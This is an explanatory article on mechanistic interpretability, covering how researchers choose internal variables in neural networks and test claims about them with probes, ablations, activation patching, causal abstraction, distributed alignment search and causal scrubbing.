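# Choosing the internal variables of a neural network: how computational systems are divided into meaningful parts

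## What is the question, and why does the choice of variables matter?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, often billions of them. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Someone who has the trained network can read every number and recompute every intermediate result, and still not know how it recognises a dog or picks the next word of a sentence. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find this out by studying the computation inside the network.

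Before researchers can explain a neural network's computation, they have to choose which internal quantities to describe, and the choice affects what they can find. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) asks whether a chatbot refused a request because of an internal concept of toxicity or only because of a surface sign of toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. A model that relies on the concept is much more likely to behave sensibly on untested requests. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs one internal quantity that represents toxicity and another that represents the mention of the group, because even careful measurement of a single quantity that mixes them can't show which one led to the refusal.

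### What a network computes

A network works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a table of weights, and usually passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The weights, or parameters, stay fixed once training ends. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and they change from input to input. One common nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron, in the sense that matters here, is one coordinate of a layer to which a function like ReLU applies separately. (Usage varies: Mueller and colleagues call any coordinate of an activation vector a neuron.)

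Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Within a layer, an attention module first moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard form of what the MLP adds. Without its constant terms, it is

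$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h),$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Because each part only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier parts have written. The entries of $\sigma(W_1 h)$ are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically many more of them than the stream has coordinates. The stream's own coordinates are not neurons in the strict sense, since no nonlinear function acts on them one at a time.

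### A program without variable names

A much-used way of thinking about the problem comes from Chris Olah's note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). Programmers write code with named variables, and a compiler turns it into binary instructions that no longer contain the names. Reverse engineers start from the binary and work out what the program does. Olah compares the study of trained networks to their work, with these parallels:

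| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Parameters |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state (memory) | Activations of a layer |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

Olah builds on this by arguing that nobody can understand a network by surveying what it does on every possible input, because the space of inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The same goes for the network's internal states. If each coordinate of a 1,280-dimensional residual stream, the width of a fairly small language model, could only be "high" or "low", there would already be about $10^{385}$ combinations. Olah now thinks that even the realistic inputs, which fill a tiny part of the space, are far too many to survey, because in almost any photograph an arbitrary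 object could be entering the frame from any side. Olah had earlier been attracted to the idea that considering only realistic inputs would solve the problem.

Reverse engineers can cope with the same explosion because a program's code is a finite description of what it does on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description of its behavior. But an instruction such as `y = x + 5` means little to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` are. Likewise, a weight specifies only how strongly one activation affects another, so it means little to someone who doesn't know what those activations represent. The reverse engineer must therefore first divide the memory into variables that can be understood one at a time, then work out what each one means. Olah concludes that finding such variables in a network is arguably the central task of the field. Researchers can avoid this task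 in special cases, such as transformers with attention modules but no MLPs, where linearity lets them describe all the operations in terms of inputs and outputs, without intermediate variables.

Olah argues that coherent variables matter more than modularity, the division of a system into parts that do separate jobs, though many people would expect the opposite. A program written as one giant function is hard to understand, but Olah says a program whose memory does not divide into coherent variables would be terrifying. That seems right, but the analogy between programs and networks is weaker in another respect. A compiled program has variables to recover because a programmer put them there, whereas a network never had source code. Olah explicitly assumes that a network's activations divide into pieces that can be understood separately.

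### Two sets of axes for one network

Even if good variables exist, the network's behaviour may not show which ones they are. A very small example is enough to see this. Let a network receive two numbers, the brightness of the left half of a picture and the brightness of the right half. Its hidden layer (the layer between input and output) has two units and simply copies them, so that $h_1$ is the left brightness and $h_2$ the right. The output is

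$$y = 3h_1 + h_2.$$

Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, which gives it two new units:

$$h_1' = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad h_2' = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

To make up for this, change the output weights from $(3, 1)$ to $(\sqrt 2,\, 2\sqrt 2)$. The output is then

$$\sqrt 2\,h_1' + 2\sqrt 2\,h_2' = (h_1 - h_2) + 2(h_1 + h_2) = 3h_1 + h_2,$$

exactly as before, for every possible picture.

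Someone who studies the original network will report that it measures left and right brightness and gives the left three times the weight. Someone who studies the rotated version will report that it measures the contrast between the halves and their total brightness, and gives the total twice the weight. Both reports are tidy and correct. No experiment on inputs and outputs could favour either one, and rotating by other angles would produce endlessly many more. The change doesn't have to be a rotation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying any invertible matrix $M$ to a model's word vectors and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow gives an identical model with completely different coordinates.

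The original and rotated networks no longer compute the same function if a nonlinear function, such as a ReLU, is applied to each hidden unit. For a picture with left brightness 1 and right brightness 2, the hidden units in the original version are $(1, 2)$. The ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 5. In the rotated version, the hidden units are about $(-0.71,\, 2.12)$. The ReLU sets the first to zero, and the output becomes 6. The outputs differ because ReLU acts along particular axes and the rotation has moved the activations relative to those axes.

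Some changes of variables are still possible, but they don't mix neurons, so they can't turn "left" and "right" into "contrast" and "total". A function that acts on each neuron separately gives the same result whether one reorders the neurons before or after applying it. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses this fact to disguise the activations of a language model. With ReLU, one can also multiply a neuron by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output.

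Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis (a basis is a set of axes for describing a vector) when something in the architecture makes its coordinate axes special in this way. Olah compares this to a processor whose operations act on whole bytes, so programs tend to keep related information in the same byte. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a single neuron stands for something, but it doesn't guarantee that the neuron does. For example, the network may have packed more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons (the superposition hypothesis).

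### The same freedom in a transformer

Real language models contain both situations side by side. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can rotate a transformer's entire residual stream without changing any output. Let $Q$ be a rotation matrix. Every weight matrix that writes to the stream gets an extra factor of $Q$, every matrix that reads from it gets the inverse, $Q^\top$, and the two cancel. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short version for a single block. The rotated block receives $Qx$ in place of $x$ and multiplies it by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ in place of $W_{\text{in}}$, and since

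$$W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q x = W_{\text{in}}x,$$

the nonlinear function inside the block gets exactly the same numbers as before. So the axes of the stream are arbitrary, while the neurons inside the MLP stay where they are.

The proof works only if transformers rescale the stream between blocks in a way that does not depend on the choice of axes. RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length, meets this condition because rotation does not change length. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, but Ashkboos and colleagues show how to move that step into the neighbouring weights. To make models smaller, they rotated the stream so that its least important directions lined up with coordinates, then deleted those coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 while keeping 99% of its performance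 on standard tasks.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a 200-million-parameter transformer, and its loss (a measure of prediction error) barely changed. But the coordinates of the same kind of model did not look arbitrary. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. The distribution of values was plainly not close to the bell curve we would expect if concepts lay along random directions, since large values would then be spread over many coordinates.

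They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. That left Adam as the leading candidate. Adam is a widely used rule for updating weights during training. It chooses a separate step size for each weight, so it treats the existing axes differently from all others. Later work supports this explanation. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a variant of Adam that computes its updates in a rotated basis, and the extreme values almost disappeared. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studied a similar freedom to choose a basis inside attention modules, where two weight matrices affect the attention scores only through their product. Singh trained pairs of transformers whose starting weights differed only by a rotation of these matrices. The paired models stayed matched under plain gradient descent, but under Adam they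 diverged at the first update, and by the end of training their products differed by 56%.

An unusual coordinate in the residual stream may therefore result from how the model was trained, and being unusual is weak evidence that the coordinate is a meaningful variable. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models did not have the extreme values in the stream, and they performed just as well.

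### From parts to meanings

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: decomposing the network into simpler parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions by testing them. The discussion here concerns decomposition and validation. The two are hard to separate because a failed test does not show whether the description was wrong or the part was never a sensible unit. Some researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with a list of concepts and looking for the part of the network that corresponds to each.

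There are many candidates for the parts. Mueller and colleagues call them mediators, meaning internal quantities that lie on the causal path from input to output, and sort them by how fine they are. Whole layers and attention modules are few and easy to test, but each does so many things that knowing it matters explains little. Single neurons are finer and can still be checked one by one, but there are too many groups of neurons to check, since $n$ neurons form $2^n$ groups. A direction is a weighted sum of neurons, and a subspace is a set of several directions. There are infinitely many of both, so researchers have to learn the weightings with an extra model, which can introduce errors of its own. Concepts may also lie along curves. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability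 Claims to Generalise*, find that the word "feature" can mean a neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary of directions, or a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). Sharkey and colleagues add that all such divisions of the activations leave out the network's mechanisms, which are largely in the weights.

"Feature" is ambiguous in a second way. It can refer to something inside the network, such as a neuron that detects curves, or to something in the picture, such as the curve. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, found that influential interpretability papers switch between these meanings, and proposed using a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a vehicle, the internal thing that carries a meaning, and its content, the meaning it carries. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.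 Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that this distinction separates the question of whether a language model represents facts about its user, which concerns content, from the question of whether it does so with single neurons or with directions that span multiple neurons, which concerns vehicles.

Choosing variables means choosing vehicles, and this comes before assigning them any content. The two observers in the brightness example disagreed about content only because they had started from different vehicles. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network must have one correct set of vehicles. They think biology manages well with several levels of description, and that a division of a network should be judged by how well it supports prediction and control for the purpose at hand. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as carving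 a network "at its joints", which suggests that it has natural divisions to find. Accurate readings alone are not enough to decide between these views. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a simple classifier that reads the sentiment of a text from a layer's activations with 95% accuracy. Many other directions in the same layer may do about as well, and the one the classifier found may only track something that tends to accompany sentiment.

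## How is a claim about an internal variable tested?

If a classifier can accurately predict sentiment from a layer's activations, those activations contain information about sentiment. Reading activations alone cannot show whether the network uses that information. Joshi and colleagues sort the evidence with a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal claims. Evidence on the lowest rung, association, shows whether certain activations go together with a chatbot's refusals. Evidence on the middle rung, intervention, shows whether changing those activations changes how often the chatbot refuses. The top rung, counterfactual, concerns a single case, such as whether a given change to the activations would have led the chatbot to refuse a particular prompt for which it gave harmful help. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one, and Joshi and colleagues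 think researchers often report correlations as if they were causes.

### Reading the activations

The simplest evidence is a list of the inputs that activate a unit most. If a neuron's top twenty images all show dogs, its strongest activations probably have something to do with dogs. But the list leaves out weaker activations and depends on which inputs the researcher searched. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that a single neuron's top examples from different collections of text can suggest conflicting interpretations.

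A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. It takes ordinary activations into account as well as extreme ones, and it gives a measurable accuracy. But a probe can find information that the network never uses. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, prove this with a tiny network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its hidden units are

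$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = a + b + c, \qquad h_3 = c,$$

and its output weights are 0, 1 and 0. A probe can read $a + b$ from $h_1$ without error, and $c$ from $h_3$ without error. It would be natural to conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. In fact the output comes from $h_2$ alone, and one could set $h_1$ and $h_3$ to anything at all without changing the answer.

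Trained networks show the same gap. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Part of the task is working out how the objects of the two sentences are related. The researchers could read this relation with probes at nearly every place they tested in the network, but changing the activations affected the answer in the way the relation should at only a few of those places. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar results, including models that encode grammatical properties their task doesn't require.

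### Changing the activations

In an ablation, researchers remove a unit's contribution and measure how much worse the network performs. They may set the unit to zero, to its average value, or to the value it takes on another input. A drop in performance suggests that the unit matters, but doesn't show what it does.

Disabling a component can make it look less or more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe how later parts of a language model partly compensate when an attention head (one of several units that work side by side in an attention module) stops working, so a head that normally matters can look unimportant. They illustrate the opposite error with zebra finches. Silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its song immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover. The sudden silencing apparently disturbs other circuits that can work without that region.

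Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different input. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one component's output, then inserts that output while running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" rather than "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. This is more informative than an ablation because the answer changes in a predictable direction, whereas almost any damage can make a model worse. But a whole component carries many kinds of information, so the result may not isolate one variable.

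In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations, often at a strength they pick by trial, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as intended. Success shows that the direction can control the behaviour under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues say that successfully steering refusal would not establish that the direction is the model's own refusal mechanism, or that it would still work on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). They also cite cases where a probe is accurate but steering along its direction does not work reliably.

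Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Most ablation and steering experiments establish only that a component is causally relevant, meaning that changing it changes the network's behaviour. To establish its causal role, a researcher has to say what the component computes and derive predictions that would fail if it computed something else.

### Swapping an intermediate result

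Causal abstraction turns this demand into a definition. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every intervention on the algorithm's variables has a matching intervention on the network, and the two always have the same effect. Geiger and colleagues explain the test with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = a + b$, keeps it at some location $L$ in its hidden layers, and then adds $c$. The test, an interchange intervention, goes like this:

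1. Run the network on a source input, say $(4, 5, 6)$, and save the activations at $L$. If the hypothesis is right, they encode $S = 9$.
2. Run the network on a base input, say $(1, 2, 3)$. Normally it would answer 6.
3. During this second run, overwrite the activations at $L$ with the saved ones, and let the rest of the network carry on.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. With $S = 9$ from the source and $c = 3$ from the base, it gives $9 + 3 = 12$.
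5. Check whether the network also answers 12.

Other hypotheses about $L$ predict different answers. If $L$ held only $a$, the answer would be $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$. If $L$ held the complete sum, the answer would be 15, and if the network never used $L$, the answer would stay at 6. The unit $h_1$ in the earlier network gives this last result, even though it passed the probe perfectly.

A single match could be luck, so the test needs many pairs of inputs. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps that come out as the algorithm predicts:

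$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps where network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{all swaps}}.$$

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) states that if IIA is 100% for all the variables, every such swap has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. Lower scores are harder to interpret because some swaps succeed by chance. Even the unused unit $h_1$ would score 6.7%, because two random pairs of digits have the same sum that often, and the correct prediction is then "no change". When the output is only yes or no, chance agreement can be 50% or more. Geiger and colleagues partly address this by singling out swaps that should change the answer.

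Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a general definition. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm and $i$ an intervention on the network. A map $\omega$ turns $i$ into an intervention on the algorithm, and a map $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every allowed $i$,

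$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

A researcher can either intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm, and will get the same result. The definition allows a variable to occupy several neurons. For example, one network checks whether two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal using two neurons, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. The inputs are equal when the two neurons have the same value, and neither neuron alone is enough to determine this.

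Exact matches of this kind are rare in networks that learned from data. Geiger and colleagues tested BERT, which answered about 88% of the sentence problems correctly, using a sample of 1,000 examples, or a million ordered pairs. They looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap agreed with their algorithm, and found a sizeable group for almost every intermediate step. The groups were much smaller for an older kind of network that got only 46% of the problems right.

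### Learning where the variable is

The swap test requires knowing where in the network the variable is, and early researchers had to guess. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that a researcher who guesses wrong may miss causal structure that is really there. There are also too many possible locations to test if the variable may lie along any direction rather than in particular neurons.

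Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, replaced the guessing with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns a rotation $R$ of a layer's activation vector and reserves some of the rotated coordinates for the variable. To perform a swap, it rotates the base and source vectors, copies the reserved coordinates from source to base, and rotates back:

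$$\hat h = R^{\top}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the reserved coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The network continues from $\hat h$, and DAS compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. DAS then adjusts $R$ by gradient descent to make the two agree more often, while the network's weights stay fixed.

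In the rotated version of the two-unit brightness network, no single unit holds the brightness of the left half, but DAS could recover it as an equal mixture of both units. It could also recover the contrast from the original version if the researcher's algorithm contained a variable for contrast. So DAS finds the best place for a variable only after someone has proposed it. The restriction to rotations matters because Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that sufficiently flexible maps can match any network to any algorithm, which is part of the problem of incompatible framings.

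In their first experiments, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found perfect alignments for two variables: whether two things are equal, and whether one word entails another. They could split the entailment variable into parts that only encoded which words were present, but they could not split the equality variable this way. A perfect alignment therefore doesn't show whether the network represents a variable as a single unit or builds it from smaller ones.

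The best-known application to a larger model is by Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), who studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in *Interpretability at Scale*. Each prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. All amounts were between 0 and 9.99 dollars. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms that would solve the task perfectly, using a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. They searched seven of the model's 32 layers at a range of token positions. The table shows the best score they found for each algorithm and the approximate score for a random rotation.

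| Proposed internal variable | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper limit? (two variables) | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The pair of limits, as one interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two algorithms that check limits did far better than the others, and they are compatible, since one uses only one of the other's two variables. Each variable needed only 5–10% of the layer's dimensions. Wu and colleagues then kept the learned rotation and changed the task. A rotation trained on one pair of limits scored 0.94 on that pair and 0.95 on another. Irrelevant text before the prompt, or a request for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the two-variable algorithm's score only from 0.86 to 0.83.

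Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a model of the same size with random weights, which cannot do the task. They found alignments in its first layer with IIA as high as 69%, slightly above the 66% achieved by always predicting the most common answer. The IIA of these alignments fell to 0% in the tests with changed prompts. A flexible search can evidently find alignments in a network that has learned nothing, so the tests with changed prompts are more convincing than the original scores. Wu and colleagues note that even a perfect score would establish a correct causal structure, but perhaps not the only one. A low score doesn't prove that the structure is absent, since the network may store the variable in a nonlinear form or use an algorithm that nobody thought to test.

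### Swaps that should change nothing

Researchers usually use an interchange intervention to test whether a swap changes the output in a particular way. Causal scrubbing, a 2022 method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead tests whether the network's behaviour stays the same under swaps that should not affect it if the hypothesis is true. The method performs as many of these swaps as possible at the same time. *Causal Scrubbing* presents this as a general way to test detailed explanations.

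In the adding network, if location $L$ holds only $a + b$, then the input $(1, 2, 3)$ should still give 6 after a researcher replaces the activations at $L$ with those from $(3, 0, 8)$, because $3 + 0 = 1 + 2$ and the third number shouldn't matter at $L$. Causal scrubbing makes such replacements throughout the network, working backwards from the output. For each part that the hypothesis mentions, the researcher uses a random input that agrees with the original one on the relevant variable. For every other part, the researcher uses any random input. If the network performs much worse after these replacements, the hypothesis is incomplete.

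Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The researchers believed the model relied on two attention heads that check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, and a third that checks that no bracket closes before it opens. On a scale where 100% is the model's normal performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled, the hypothesis recovered 88% when it included an account of where the two counting heads get their information, 84% when it instead included an account of the third head's inputs, and 72% when it included both. More detailed hypotheses permit more swaps, with up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so they are easier to refute.

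A popular explanation of induction heads did less well under this method. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token after it will come next. A simple version of the explanation recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer model. After several additions, such as letting the head compare three consecutive tokens rather than one, the figure rose to 86%.

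Passing causal scrubbing does not prove that an explanation is correct. Redwood Research point out that the method cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate an explanation that leaves out circuits that suppress another circuit, if those circuits only hurt performance on the inputs studied. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which helped convince the team to leave the field a few months later. Shlegeris thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of anything but a toy model. A commenter replied that explanations of small models doing modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

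### Scores that depend on the ablation

Redwood Research chose random replacement over zeros and averages because they wanted to test whether a component carries information relevant to the task, which is different from testing whether the network would work equally well without it. Suppose a component's activation is always either $-1$ or $1$, equally often. Its average is 0, a value that later layers may never have received during training, so the network may fail because of the strange value rather than because it has lost information. A random replacement avoids this problem because it is always $-1$ or $1$.

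The problem is wider than this one choice. Researchers often propose a circuit for some behaviour, and call it faithful to the extent that it preserves the full model's performance when they ablate everything else. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), such scores depend on how one carries out the ablation. An experimenter has to choose:

- how finely to divide the network;
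- whether to ablate the parts themselves or the connections between them;
- what to put in their place;
- whether to do so at every token or only at some;
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one;
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

The earlier studies the paper compares all differ from one another in at least one of these respects, so one circuit may score higher than another more because of the procedure than because of the circuit. Hu and colleagues add that patching results vary with how researchers corrupt the input and how they measure success.

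### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

A more surprising objection concerns swaps that work exactly as predicted. Makelov and colleagues constructed a network that just copies its input $x$ to its output. Its hidden layer is $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$ and its output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3.$$

The network passes $x$ to the output through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ varies with $x$ but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is zero on every normal input. Suppose a researcher patches along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, from a source where $x = 5$ into a base where $x = 1$. The base activations are $(1, 0, 1)$. Along the chosen direction, the difference between source and base comes entirely from $h_1$, but the patch spreads it evenly over $h_1$ and $h_2$, adding 2 to each. The result is $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is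 $0 + 4 + 1 = 5$. This matches the source's output, so the swap succeeds, but it does so by activating $h_2$ and leaves $h_3$ unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then hands someone a bottle of milk, the model can fill in "Mary" as the recipient. Earlier work had found that several attention heads pass on information about which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues patched activations between sentences with the two names in opposite orders, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. Patching the whole MLP strengthened the preference by 8%, but patching a single direction that DAS found inside it removed 46.7% of the preference. When they took out the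 part of this direction that cannot affect the output, the figure fell to 13.5%, as expected if most of the effect came from combining a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

For comparison, a direction that DAS found in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference, enough to reverse it on average, and still removed 127.5% after the same correction. MLPs offer many more opportunities for the illusion. This one's 3,072 neurons write to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on anything later. The choice of measure also matters, because the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and someone who looked only at answers would hardly have noticed the effect.

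Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the cases seen in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The toy network partly supports the first objection. Makelov and colleagues note that its hidden layer can be rotated so that the "illusory" direction becomes the faithful one, and the other axes become one disconnected and one dormant direction. In that network, the difference between a real variable and an illusion therefore depends on the choice of axes. They argue that the same move isn't available in GPT-2, because the rotation would have to mix the activations of two different components, the MLP and the residual stream. Another possible objection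 is that the MLP really contains two variables whose effects normally cancel, and that the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP that lies between two communicating components. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, it is easy to compare a direction with the whole component and to remove its disconnected part, and a direction that fails both checks is a poor candidate for a variable.

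### Activations outside their normal range

Dormant pathways are part of a more general problem. An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and the network's reaction may then reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such states with three common techniques, including DAS in the Alpaca experiment. Swapping coordinates almost always produces such states. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc, combining the horizontal position of a point at its right edge with the vertical position of a point at its top gives a point outside the disc.

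Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others are not. In one of their examples, a hidden unit computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is zero for every natural input of class A or class B. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, $(0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0,\, -0.5)$. This changes the B input $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ to $(0.5,\, 0.5,\, 1,\, -0.5)$, and the unit's value becomes $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$. The network now outputs A, as the researcher hoped, but only because of a unit that is inactive for every natural A input.

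Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty to DAS that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural ones with the same variable values. In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty brought the activations closer to their natural range without lowering IIA. They warn that the penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out. They also had no method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

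Liu and Chen (2026) studied that question in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see which successful interventions had relied on them. The tasks included choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that" and making a verb agree with its subject.

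Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect swaps that worked through a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These swaps were, if anything, closer to normal activations than the others. Liu and Chen did better by repeating each run while holding later neurons within the ranges they have on natural prompts with the same answer, then checking whether the effect disappeared. This test scored 0.82 or more when individual neurons in the pathway left their normal range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models, and no refinement was reliable in every case.

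DAS was particularly good at finding the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when DAS learned its rotation on a model whose pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, that pathway supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of successful interventions. This supports Makelov and colleagues' worry about optimised directions. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range, which is closer to Wu and colleagues' position on how often the problem occurs in ordinary models. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30% on verb agreement, but only with a form of DAS that Liu and Chen had deliberately kept away from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These figures could be too low, since the check can miss pathways whose neurons all stay within their usual ranges.

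## Are single neurons the right variables?

Neurons are the natural candidates to try first. Researchers can find them without an extra model and switch each one off separately, and the nonlinear function inside an MLP distinguishes their axes from all other directions. But most interpretability researchers came to regard single neurons as poor variables, and no one seriously challenged that view until 2026.

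### The case against neurons

Doubts about single neurons are older than modern networks. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart contrasted two ways for a network to store concepts. In a local scheme, each concept has its own unit. In a distributed scheme, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Ten on-off units can represent only ten concepts in a local scheme, but they can form 1,024 patterns. In the same year Paul Smolensky distinguished a neural description of a network, which uses units as coordinates, from a conceptual description, which uses patterns. The two descriptions work equally well in a linear network, as in the example of left and right brightness, but Smolensky pointed out that nonlinear units break this equivalence.

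Evidence from trained networks came later. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, examined individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Many were interpretable. Some respond to curves at a particular angle, and *Curve detectors*, a follow-up that looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, concluded that any second function of these neurons would have to be rare. But neuron 55 in layer 4e responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The network also seemed to form a clean car detector in one layer and then spread it across neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs.

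A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* explains the cat and car neuron in what became the standard way. As far as anyone could tell, cats and cars had no relevant feature in common, and the neuron just happened to respond to both. Such neurons make circuits hard to interpret. A strong positive weight from this neuron to a later unit might be there because of cats, cars or both.

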